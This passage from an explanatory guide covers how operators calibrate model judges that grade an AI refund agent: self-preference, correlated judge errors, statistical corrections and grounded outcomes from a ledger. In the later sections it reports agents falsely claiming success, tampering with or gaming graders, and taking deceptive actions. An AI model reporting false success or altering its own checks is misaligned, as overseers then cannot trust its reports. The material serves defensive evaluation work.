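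Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce its bias toward its own work. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that more reasoning did not reduce self-preference on IFEval.

Ordinary tests of a judge can easily miss this bias. Developers often check how well a judge separates successes from failures on a fixed set of labeled transcripts, but many of those transcripts come from other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had actually just produced, so a test has to include such cases. In the computer-use tasks, some bias also appeared when the model rated actions it had not produced.

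Merely telling the model who wrote a patch had little effect, typically less than 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. This is compatible with Chae and colleagues' result, a similarly small shift of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Chae and colleagues measured their shift precisely enough to show that it was not chance, while Khullar and colleagues were comparing theirs with the much larger effect of the action's position in the conversation.

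These tasks were short, so the size of the bias in an agent session with hundreds of steps remains uncertain. A simple remedy is to copy the transcript into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes more compute than a follow-up question, which can reuse the model's processing of the conversation so far. It may still be worth doing, especially since the refund agent writes its closing report in the position where the bias is strongest.

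### Blind spots that different models share

A false success has the same effect on an agent's record whether it comes from favouritism or poor judgement. The problem therefore remains even if most apparent favouritism is poor judgement, as Roytburg and colleagues' result suggests. If the refund agent's own model, acting as judge, had produced the 80 false successes in the earlier example, the agent would have been promoted in either case.

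If the judge passed most of those 80 failures out of favouritism, a judge from another model family might pass only 20 of them, and the recorded rate would fall from 88% to 82%. But the judge may have passed them because it treats a reply of "accepted" from the payment tool as proof that the customer has the money. A new judge that does the same would pass the same 80 cases, and the recorded rate would stay at 88%.

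Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined judges that graded other models' answers to test questions. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider, so a bigger model from the same company may be a poor substitute for an outside judge.

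Some operators use a panel of several judges and take the majority verdict. The value of a panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics to measure this:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Each judge adds a full vote if *r* is 0, but the whole panel is worth only one vote if *r* is 1.

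Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected under independence. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar test sets, the best single judge beat the panel.

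These questions are often ambiguous, and judging an agent's transcript is a different task. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem with newer judges on another task, choosing the better of two responses. The table gives the results for 400 pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
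| Small models with downloadable weights | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the small models made the panel's errors more independent, because their errors had little in common with those of the leading models. Choosing judges from three different companies did not have this effect. The small models also made more errors, and the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strongest judges. On another set of 300 pairs, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the three strongest judges. The number of effective votes therefore helps an operator decide how far to trust agreement between judges, but it doesn't identify the most accurate panel.

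Even a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. Their errors were still correlated, and the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Suppose that each of three judges passes 20% of failures at the refund shop. One judge would pass 40 of the agent's 200 failures. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority vote would pass about 21, and requiring all three to agree would pass about two. If the judges always made the same errors, both rules would still pass 40, so a unanimous verdict would look like strong evidence but add nothing to a single judge's verdict.

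Panels are more useful against favouritism, because the other members can outvote a judge that prefers its own work. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families and found that the false-pass rate for GPT-5's LiveCodeBench failures fell from 20 times the rate for unrelated models to about four times. Some self-preference remained, partly because the five judges tended to pass the same failures. On IFEval, the panel did not clearly reduce self-preference for any of its members. The shop would do better to leave the agent's own model family out of the panel.

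### Testing the shop's own judge

Published results vary too much between judges and tasks for an operator to rely on a figure from them. The refund shop can run its own test as follows.

1. Collect successes and failures that the shop has confirmed in the payment processor's ledger, and hide the outcomes from the judge. Without known answers, the shop can't distinguish a generous judge from a good agent.
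2. Have an agent built on another model family attempt the same cases in a test copy of the shop's systems. Compare cases in which both agents failed, if possible by making the same mistake.
3. Give each transcript to the judge in a new conversation, as material from the user. Remove the models' names and any wording that presents the work as the judge's own.
4. Repeat the test with at least one judge from another family, and record which failures each judge passes as well as how many.
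5. If the shop plans to ask the agent about its own work in the same conversation, test that format too, using work that the agent has just done. Compare the answers with the same model's verdicts in a new conversation.

The shop then calculates how often each judge passed each agent's failures. The invented figures below show four results it might get. The "own-model judge" is the model that runs the refund agent.

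| Likely explanation | Own-model judge, refund agent's failures | Own-model judge, other agent's failures | Outside judge, refund agent's failures | Outside judge, other agent's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | 40% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| A weak judge | 40% | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| A blind spot that both judges share | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Refund agent's failures are harder to spot | 40% | 15% | 40% | 15% |

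Without the outside judge, the shop could mistake hard-to-spot failures for favouritism, because the own-model judge's figures are the same in both rows. A judge that repeats its own agent's particular mistakes would also produce the favouritism row. The shop doesn't have to tell favouritism from repeated mistakes, because the outside judge passes fewer of the agent's failures in either case.

Replacing a weak judge can also help, but not if both judges pass 40% of the refund agent's failures. The shop then has to give the judges better evidence, such as the ledger entry, or stop relying on them for those cases.

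The shop needs about 50 failures from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 15% at the 5% significance level, and about 150 for a difference between 40% and 25%. It should also include successes, because a judge that passes few failures may reject a lot of good work too.

For a panel of judges, the shop can use the same cases to calculate how strongly the judges' errors are correlated and how many independent votes the panel is effectively worth. It should calculate these separately for the cases where the work failed, since passing those can inflate the record. If a second judge passes almost exactly the same failures as the first, adding its verdicts will make the record look better supported without making it more accurate.

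## Calibrating a model grader against known outcomes

A judge from another model family can still be wrong in the agent's favour, because the agent wrote much of the transcript the judge reads. The shop therefore has to calibrate its judge by measuring how often it is wrong on cases with known outcomes and correcting the record accordingly.

### How well judges detect false success

Advani ran the largest test of this kind, using 9,876 transcripts from tau2-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a phone company. The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program compared the final state of the system with the state the task required, and found 8,146 successes and 1,730 failures. Advani then searched the closing messages of the failures for set phrases. He labelled a message a false success if it contained a phrase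 such as "has been processed" and no admission of failure, and an admitted failure if it contained an admission and no such phrase. About a fifth of the failures fitted neither label. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 labelled failures.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the phone company tasks. In the phone tasks, the simulated customer could check the system independently, which may make it harder for an agent to claim success falsely. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because he had only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in other ways too. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

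Five judges then read a sample of the transcripts and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Advani tried prompts that included a checklist or asked the judge to review the conversation turn by turn, and others that left out the closing message or everything the agent had written. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, reached an AUROC of only 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones. Giving Sonnet the benchmark's description of the correct result didn't help (0.63). Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 peaked at 0.54 and 0.57. None of the agents came from their model families, so self-preference cannot explain these results.

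Confident language explains part of the judges' errors, since it raised their ratings whatever the real outcome. But removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the judges must also have missed evidence elsewhere in the transcript.

Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, where agents report a status instead of writing a closing message. He used 1,879 failed runs from the two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure. The agent had reported success in 75.8% of them. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.54. Advani attributes this to judges taking a long series of actions as a sign of completion, even if the agent had only read data. However, this result is weaker evidence against judges than the tau2-bench result. Every run had failed, so the AUROC measures how well a judge separated failures reported as successes from failures the agent admitted. A perfect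 judge would mark every run as incomplete and score about 0.5.

Simple text classifiers did better. On tau2-bench tasks outside its training data, a classifier that weighs only words and two-word phrases had an AUROC of 0.85, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The best AppWorld classifier reached 0.95, but it too was separating reported from admitted failures, which an operator can do by reading the agent's status.

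Advani also compared the two methods as ways to pick transcripts for human review. When each flagged 10% of transcripts, a classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. These figures aren't comparable because the two methods were tested on sets with different shares of false successes. The accuracy of the flags implies a share of about 7% in the classifier's set and nearly half in the judge's. Flagging 10% of the judge's set could therefore catch at most about 21% of its false successes. The AUROCs, which don't depend on this share, still favour the classifier, but by a smaller margin.

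All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The detector based on GPT-6 Astra, for example, caught 87% of unfaithful claims in programming agents' reports. The classifiers' weakness is that they depend on the vocabulary of one domain. When Advani trained one on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 100 examples each of false success and admitted failure from the new domain brought it back up to 0.83. Unlike the judges, the classifiers had learned from known outcomes in the same kind of work. A team with a ledger can give its judge a similar advantage by measuring the judge's errors and correcting for them.

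### Correcting the pass rate

The shop first draws a random sample of the agent's closed cases and looks up each one in the payment processor's ledger. The judge marks the sampled transcripts with the same model version, prompt and pass mark that it uses for the full record. The shop then compares these marks with the ledger to get the judge's true-positive rate, *t*, and its false-positive rate, *f*. The sample has to include cases that the judge marked as failing, because the shop can't calculate either rate from passing cases alone.

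If the judge passes a share *p* of the whole record, the estimated success rate is

corrected rate = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

This is the earlier formula for a grader's recorded rate, solved for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges.

Suppose the shop checks 100 cases and finds 80 successes and 20 failures. The judge passed 76 of the successes and 9 of the failures, so *t* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.45. On the full record of 1,000 cases, the judge passes 760 of the 800 successes and 90 of the 200 failures, for a pass rate of 85%. The correction gives (0.85 − 0.45) ÷ (0.95 − 0.45), or 80%, which is the agent's true rate.

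The correction applies only to the total. The shop learns that about 90 of the 850 passes are false, but not which ones.

The shop must also measure both rates on this agent's own work. Suppose it measured *f* on other models' transcripts and got 0.45, but the judge passes 67.5% of this agent's failures. That is a relative increase of 50%, within the range Pombal and colleagues found for self-preference on programming problems. The judge now passes 760 successes and 135 failures, or 89.5% of the record. Using the old value of *f*, the shop calculates (0.895 − 0.45) ÷ 0.50 = 89% and promotes the agent, since its threshold is 88%. The right value gives (0.895 − 0.675) ÷ (0.95 − 0.675) = 80% again.

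### What happens when *t* and *f* are close

The correction divides by *t* − *f*, so a small difference magnifies errors in the measurements. For the refund judge, the difference is 0.5, which doubles any error in *p*. If *f* were 0.85, the difference would be 0.1 and the same error would grow tenfold.

Errors in *f* matter more too. If the shop measures 0.40 when *f* is actually 0.45, it gets a corrected rate of 82% instead of 80%. If it measures 0.80 when *f* is actually 0.85, it gets 87%. When *t* and *f* are equal, the judge passes the same share of successes and failures, so its pass rate carries no information about the agent and the formula divides by zero. Sampling error can also push the result below 0% or above 100%, and Lee and colleagues set such results to the nearer limit.

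They give the variance of the corrected rate, *s*, as

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *s*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *s*² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*t* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of cases in the record, *m*₀ the number of checked failures and *m*₁ the number of checked successes. The 95% margin is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues add slight adjustments for small samples, and the resulting intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time in their simulations.

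With 100 checked cases, the refund shop's margin is about 12 percentage points either way, so it can't rule out a true rate of 88%. The shop would get a smaller margin, about 8 points, by ignoring the judge and using the 80 successes among its 100 checked cases to estimate a rate of 80%.

Using human labels to correct a model judge often gives a less precise estimate than using those labels alone. Lee and colleagues found this for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, correcting the judge gave the more precise estimate. A corrected judge is therefore most useful when it is accurate and marks far more cases than the shop can check, or when the shop wants an estimate for a later month in which it has checked nothing.

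Lee and colleagues also show how to make better use of a fixed number of checks. The correction uses only *t* and *f*, so the checked cases don't have to contain successes and failures in their natural proportions. For the refund judge, by their rule, about a third of the checked cases should be failures, compared with a fifth in a random sample. The extra failures should still resemble the agent's ordinary ones, or the measured *f* will be wrong.

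### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many judge scores with a few known outcomes. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2023. Instead of estimating *t* and *f* separately, it subtracts the judge's average overstatement. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the formula for a judge that passes or fails each case amounts to

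estimate = *p* − (1/*m*) × Σ (judge's verdict − true outcome)

The sum runs over the *m* checked cases, and the verdict and outcome are each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the refund sample, the judge passed 85 of the 100 cases but only 80 had succeeded, so it overstated the success rate by 5 points. Subtracting 5 points from the 85% on the full record gives 80%.

A poor judge can add more noise than information. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, that it estimates from the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that the weight is near 0 when the judge adds nothing and near 1 when the judge is accurate. With large samples, the resulting estimate is never less precise than one based on the checked cases alone.

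The table compares the methods for an agent with a true success rate of 80%. In this example, the shop has checked a random sample of 475 cases, and each judge has marked 10,000 others. Both judges pass 95% of real successes.

| Method | 95% margin if the judge passes 45% of failures | 95% margin if the judge passes 10% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Checked cases only | ±3.6 points | ±3.6 points |
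| Correction with *t* and *f* | ±5.5 points | ±2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.3 points | ±2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with a weight (PPI++) | ±3.0 points | ±2.1 points |

The weighted version is the most precise for both judges, but it barely improves on the checked cases when the judge is poor. It also needs the checked cases to come from the same mix of work as the rest. Suppose the agent's true rate falls to 60% the next month while *t* and *f* stay the same, so the judge passes 75% of cases. The correction with *t* and *f* gives (0.75 − 0.45) ÷ 0.50 = 60%, the correct rate, but subtracting the previous month's 5 points gives 70%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They kept the true rate at 50% and varied the success rate of the calibration cases from 25% to 75%, and only the correction with *t* and *f* remained unbiased.

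The shop could therefore use PPI++ in months when it has checked a new random sample and the correction in between.

Researchers have begun to use both methods with model judges. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* describes evalstats, a software package that doesn't report statistics from a judge with fewer than 15 labelled cases, because prediction-powered inference can do worse than ordinary methods when labels are very scarce. For the refund agent, 15 random cases would contain only about three failures, so 15 is a bare minimum. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to rankings.

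*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction in a study of reviews of scientific papers. An automated judge marked 65,704 pairs of items as similar or not. On pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of 94 other pairs as similar, so *t* was 0.87 and *f* was 0.03. To calculate the margin of error, the researchers repeatedly resampled the 82 papers as whole units, because pairs from the same paper are not independent. The refund shop could resample whole days in the same way, since one payment outage can cause many failures. The researchers also note that the correction assumes constant error rates across all the pairs.

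### When to recalibrate

That assumption can fail even if the judge stays the same, because *f* is an average over different kinds of failure. Suppose half of the refund agent's failures produce an error message and half are silent rejections by the bank. If the judge passes 10% of the failures with an error message and 80% of the silent ones, *f* is 45%. A new version of the agent avoids many of the failures with an error message, so silent rejections make up three-quarters of those that remain. The judge now passes 62.5% of failures, so the shop's old correction, which assumes 45%, would exaggerate the agent's improvement.

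A new version may also be better at producing work that graders score highly. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one writer's impression, but an operator can test it by measuring *f* again for the new version. The shop would need about 75 failures from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in *f* from 45% to 67.5%.

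Changing the judge, even just its prompt, also calls for new measurements. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge whose prompt contained worked examples with yes or no verdicts, and changed only the balance of the examples while keeping the answers under evaluation fixed. With mostly "yes" examples, the judge accepted far more answers, which inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one set of questions and 15.6 on another. An equal skew towards "no" had no comparable effect, and the judge stayed close to the human consensus. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four different selections of them. This removes the inflation, but the judge's verdicts on individual answers remain unreliable, so the shop would still need to check them against its ledger.

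The third reason to recalibrate is a new mix of tasks. If the shop starts using its refund agent for exchanges or cancelled subscriptions, the agent will fail in new ways that don't appear in the old sample. The shop should measure *t* and *f* for each type of task if it has enough cases. It should also check a few random cases every month, because customers and payment systems can change without notice.

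### Work without a known outcome

Calibration is hardest for open-ended work, such as research, where there is no record of outcomes to check the grader against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and the correct answer for each pair is the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred.

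Getting usable answers took considerable effort. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored proposals written by a model. At first, their preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues then had pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The final test includes only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of its answers.

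The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the answers when it reasoned for longer, up from 48%. The other models did no better than chance. Some models' preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. With only 92 pairs, a score has to be about 10 points away from 50% to be distinguishable from chance, so small differences between models mean little.

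A judge this weak is almost useless for correcting a record. If a judge were right 60% of the time about both good and bad work, *t* would be 0.6 and *f* would be 0.4, and the correction would multiply any error in the pass rate by five.

The answers may also be wrong, which makes *t* and *f* hard to measure. Suppose each pair has a correct answer and that two researchers, equally reliable and making independent errors, agree 77% of the time. Each would then be right about 87% of the time, and a perfect judge would appear to be wrong in about 13% of cases. In practice, there may be no single correct answer. Baig and colleagues examined the researchers' discussions and traced 17% of disagreements to misreading, which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility matter.

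More time might also help. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent 90 minutes on 15 proposals before the discussion, or about six minutes on each.

Some parts of open-ended work have measurable results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given score by designing experiments and interpreting the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best human expert. This doesn't contradict the TASTE results, because choosing experiments for a fixed goal is a different skill from judging which goals are worth pursuing. But an operator could use the results of experiments to calibrate a judge of experimental plans, and has only expert opinion for calibrating a judge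 of research proposals.

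## Getting outcomes the agent did not produce

A shop can calibrate a judge only if it already knows how some cases really ended. For refunds, the payment processor's ledger is a good source of these grounded outcomes. Other kinds of work need other sources, and the shop can misuse even a good one, for example by reading the ledger too early.

### Four conditions for a grounded outcome

An outcome is grounded if the operator defines success before the run, reads the result from the real state of the system, keeps the check where the agent can neither see nor change it, and waits long enough for failures to appear.

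Checking the system the agent was supposed to change keeps the agent's own claim out of the record. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who asks an AI support agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty, and the customer only finds out at check-in.

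The operator also has to confirm that the agent caused the result. ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test environment, gives each run a fresh set of records that only the agent's tools can change. In a live shop, an employee might send the $60 after the customer complains, so the shop has to match the payment to the agent's own request.

Defining success in advance stops the shop from settling on a definition that the results happen to meet. The definition should cover what must stay the same as well as what must change, since an agent that refunds the right customer may also have refunded someone else. It should also include something that an idle agent wouldn't achieve. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service tests that Advani used. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer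 wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses passed all of these tasks and outscored an agent based on GPT-4o. So when the shop's rules forbid a refund, the shop should also require that the agent told the customer so.

An agent that can edit the check can change its result, and one that can read the check can try to pass it without doing the task. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, scored programming agents with the tests from human developers' original solutions. It didn't show the agents these tests, so they were much less likely to be able to game them. The refund agent can know that the money has to reach the customer's card, as long as it doesn't know how or when the shop will check.

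Waiting matters because some failures show up late. Suppose the payment system initially accepts 90 of the refund agent's 200 failed refunds, and the bank then rejects 60 of them within a day and the other 30 within five days. If the shop reads the ledger immediately, it counts 890 successes out of 1,000 and promotes the agent, because the threshold for promotion is 88%. After one day it counts 830, and after five days the true 800. The shop can set the waiting period based on how long past rejections took, and mark each case as pending until that period ends.

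### Plausible steps that end in the wrong result

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the research paper on ThinkingBox, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 workflows in retail, travel, car insurance and internal staff support. Each model attempted each workflow 20 times. Hidden checks compared the final records with the required ones and failed any run with a wrong, missing or extra change.

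Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, succeeding in 66.5% of runs, and it completed 47.5% of the workflows in all 20 attempts. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every workflow, it would complete only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row, so it must be very reliable on some workflows and poor on others. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the workflows but every time on only 10.9%. One grounded success is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed at the same task again.

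Many of the failed runs ended cleanly after the agent had made a valid change to the records. Li and colleagues sorted the failures by their main visible symptom, and the table shows the average over 14 models.

| Symptom | Share of failures | What a reader of the transcript would see |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecovered tool problem | 79.9% | An error or an unsuccessful lookup, after which the agent sometimes carries on as if the action had worked |
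| Wrong change | 10.3% | A successful tool call that changed the wrong record or set the wrong value |
| Incomplete response | 7.0% | An attempted change, followed by a contradictory or unfinished answer |
| No change attempted | 2.9% | Lookups only |

A careful reader could catch some of the tool problems, because they leave a trace. But an error message doesn't prove failure, since an agent can retry and succeed. Wrong changes are harder to catch because the call worked, and the reader would have to know which record the agent should have changed. Wrong changes made up 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 27.8% of the failures of an older OpenAI model, o3-pro.

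A test that checks the agent's steps can also reject good work. An agent might open the support ticket before the booking, or skip a lookup it doesn't need, and still leave the right records. Microsoft therefore advises developers to test the outcome and to check particular steps only when the task requires or forbids them.

Meeting some requirements leaves no record in a database. In the quiet-room task, the agent must tell the customer that the request depends on availability, and ThinkingBox uses a model judge for that check only. Thirty of the 507 workflows include such checks, so their results are partly model-graded.

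### Evidence that the agent hands over

An outcome is still self-reported if the agent produced or selected the evidence for it, such as a screenshot, a log file or a confirmation number. A screenshot of a "refund paid" page could show an earlier case, a test version of the shop or a mock-up that the agent built. If a programming agent wrote its own tests, passing them shows only that the code does what the agent expected.

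METR's *Progress Report* (2026) studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, either to complete them or to appear to have done so. An agent that is willing to fake a result could presumably fake the evidence for it too. METR collected its incidents from public reports, private reports by the companies and its own tests, so they don't show how often agents do this in ordinary work.

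The shop can still use the agent's evidence to find the real record. If the agent supplies a transaction number, the shop can look it up in the ledger using its own access. It should confirm that the amount, customer and date match, because a genuine number might belong to a different refund.

Tool results in the transcript are more reliable than a screenshot if the software that runs the agent records them, because the agent can't rewrite them. But the agent chose which tools to call and when, and a bank may reject a transfer days after the tool returns "accepted".

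### Keeping the score out of the agent's reach

Agents have gamed graders in practice. In 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US standards agency NIST, searched the logs of its own evaluations and found agents that had obtained leaked answers and others that had satisfied the grader without doing the intended task. In one set of 498 programming tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five with code that didn't solve the problem. People confirmed each successful case of cheating, though the search may have missed others.

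Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's tests, but attempts were much more common. Some models tried to alter the programming tests, but this never worked because the scoring system restored the originals before grading.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how much this kind of protection helps. They asked agents to improve the score of a machine-learning model, without suggesting that they tamper with the scoring. In half of the runs, the agent tried to change how the score was calculated or reported. These attempts succeeded when the score came from code in the agent's own workspace, but none did when the researchers computed the score from a clean copy outside that workspace. Locking the scoring in this way increased the median running time by about 25–31%.

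Both language models in the study were small and old by current standards. The researchers also used two agent designs in equal numbers, and one design could account for most of the attempts. So the 50% rate is a poor guide to how often a current agent would tamper. But the defence doesn't depend on that rate, because the agent's edits never reach the copy that produces the score.

A clean copy doesn't stop an agent from reading the answers. When Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks, protecting only the score left the held-out answers exposed in every run, and protecting only the answers left the score exposed, so they had to protect both. For the refund shop, this means running the check as a separate program that queries the payment processor directly. The agent should have no access to the program, its settings or its stored results.

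### Where outcomes can come from

A ledger is only one of the places where an operator can find out how a task ended.

| Source | Cost | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of database states | Low per case once the check exists | Seconds, or days if a payment can bounce | Overlooks changes outside the records it compares |
| Executable tests | Writing and maintaining the tests | Minutes | Rejects correct work or passes incomplete work |
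| Confirmation by a counterparty | Low for the shop, but takes the other party's time | Days | No answer, or an answer based on what the agent said |
| Planted cases with known answers | Building realistic cases | Short, since the shop controls the case | The agent recognises the case or finds the answer |
| Human review | High per case | Hours or days | Reviewers disagree, or approve without looking |
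| Later reversals and complaints | Low, since they arrive anyway | Weeks or months | Nobody notices or reports the failure |

ThinkingBox can compare whole databases because its developers know what every record should contain at the end. A live shop's database changes constantly as other customers place orders, so the shop can compare only the records that belong to the case and look for unexpected changes under the agent's account. The check also has to accept every correct result. If a customer may choose store credit, a check that accepts only a card payment will mark some correct work as a failure.

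Executable tests suit work that a computer can run, such as program code. They are quick and inexpensive to repeat, but they can go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a set of computer-use tests. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

A counterparty is someone on the other side of the transaction, such as the customer or the bank. The bank is the better source for a refund, because a customer may just be repeating the agent's message that the money is on its way. If the shop asks the customer, it should ask whether $60 has arrived on the card. Asking whether the customer was satisfied would reveal almost nothing, as the conversations rated by Bodhwani and colleagues showed. The shop shouldn't count a missing reply as a yes.

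To plant cases, the shop places orders under invented customers and mixes them with real ones. It can include refunds that the agent should refuse, which may be rare in ordinary work. The answers have to stay private. CAISI's agents found some answers on the internet and one in a file left in the test environment. Public test sets can also end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a widely used set of 500 programming problems from real projects. Every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

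Human review can cover qualities that no program measures, but it is less consistent than it looks. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects from SWE-bench Verified. Most of the changes had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written changes.

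METR used that 68% figure to adjust for inconsistent reviewing. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, METR counted this as 50%, because 34 is half of 68. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. With only 47 human changes, the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The models were also from 2025 or earlier and had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human developer usually would.

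Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were merely badly written. An operator therefore has to decide whether "success" means the code works or the project would accept it, since an agent could have a good record by one standard and a poor one by the other.

Human approval can also become a formality, especially if the reviewer is busy and sees only the agent's summary. If a reviewer approves every case, the approvals don't help distinguish successes from failures. The shop can test for this by secretly adding known failures to the queue. If a reviewer approves 12 out of 20 known failures, the false-positive rate is about 60%, which is worse than that of the judge the shop was trying to calibrate. Reviewers will probably do better if they see the ledger entry instead of the agent's account of it.

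Reversals, disputed charges and complaints arrive without extra work. They are good evidence of failure, but their absence is only weak evidence of success, since a customer might never notice a missing $60. The shop should let these reports change a recorded success to a failure, but never a failure to a success.

### When the check itself is wrong

Automatic checks also make mistakes. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, choosing ones that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The flaw rate among the other 362 could be much lower, because OpenAI picked hard problems to audit.

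In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict about how the agent solved the problem. One test looked for a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that didn't use it failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one.

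METR found that tests rejected valid work much less often. Its maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where this had happened. The sample was small and included weaker models, whose failures were probably more often due to wrong code. OpenAI examined problems that a stronger model kept failing. As an agent improves, errors in the check may account for a growing share of its remaining recorded failures.

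OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer set's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Faulty tests can inflate a track record as well as deflate it, because some check so little that incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for a review that relied on AI agents.

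These audits are a reason to test the check before using it. The refund shop can run it on four cases that it has prepared itself:

1. A correct refund, which should pass.
2. A case in which nobody did anything, which should fail.
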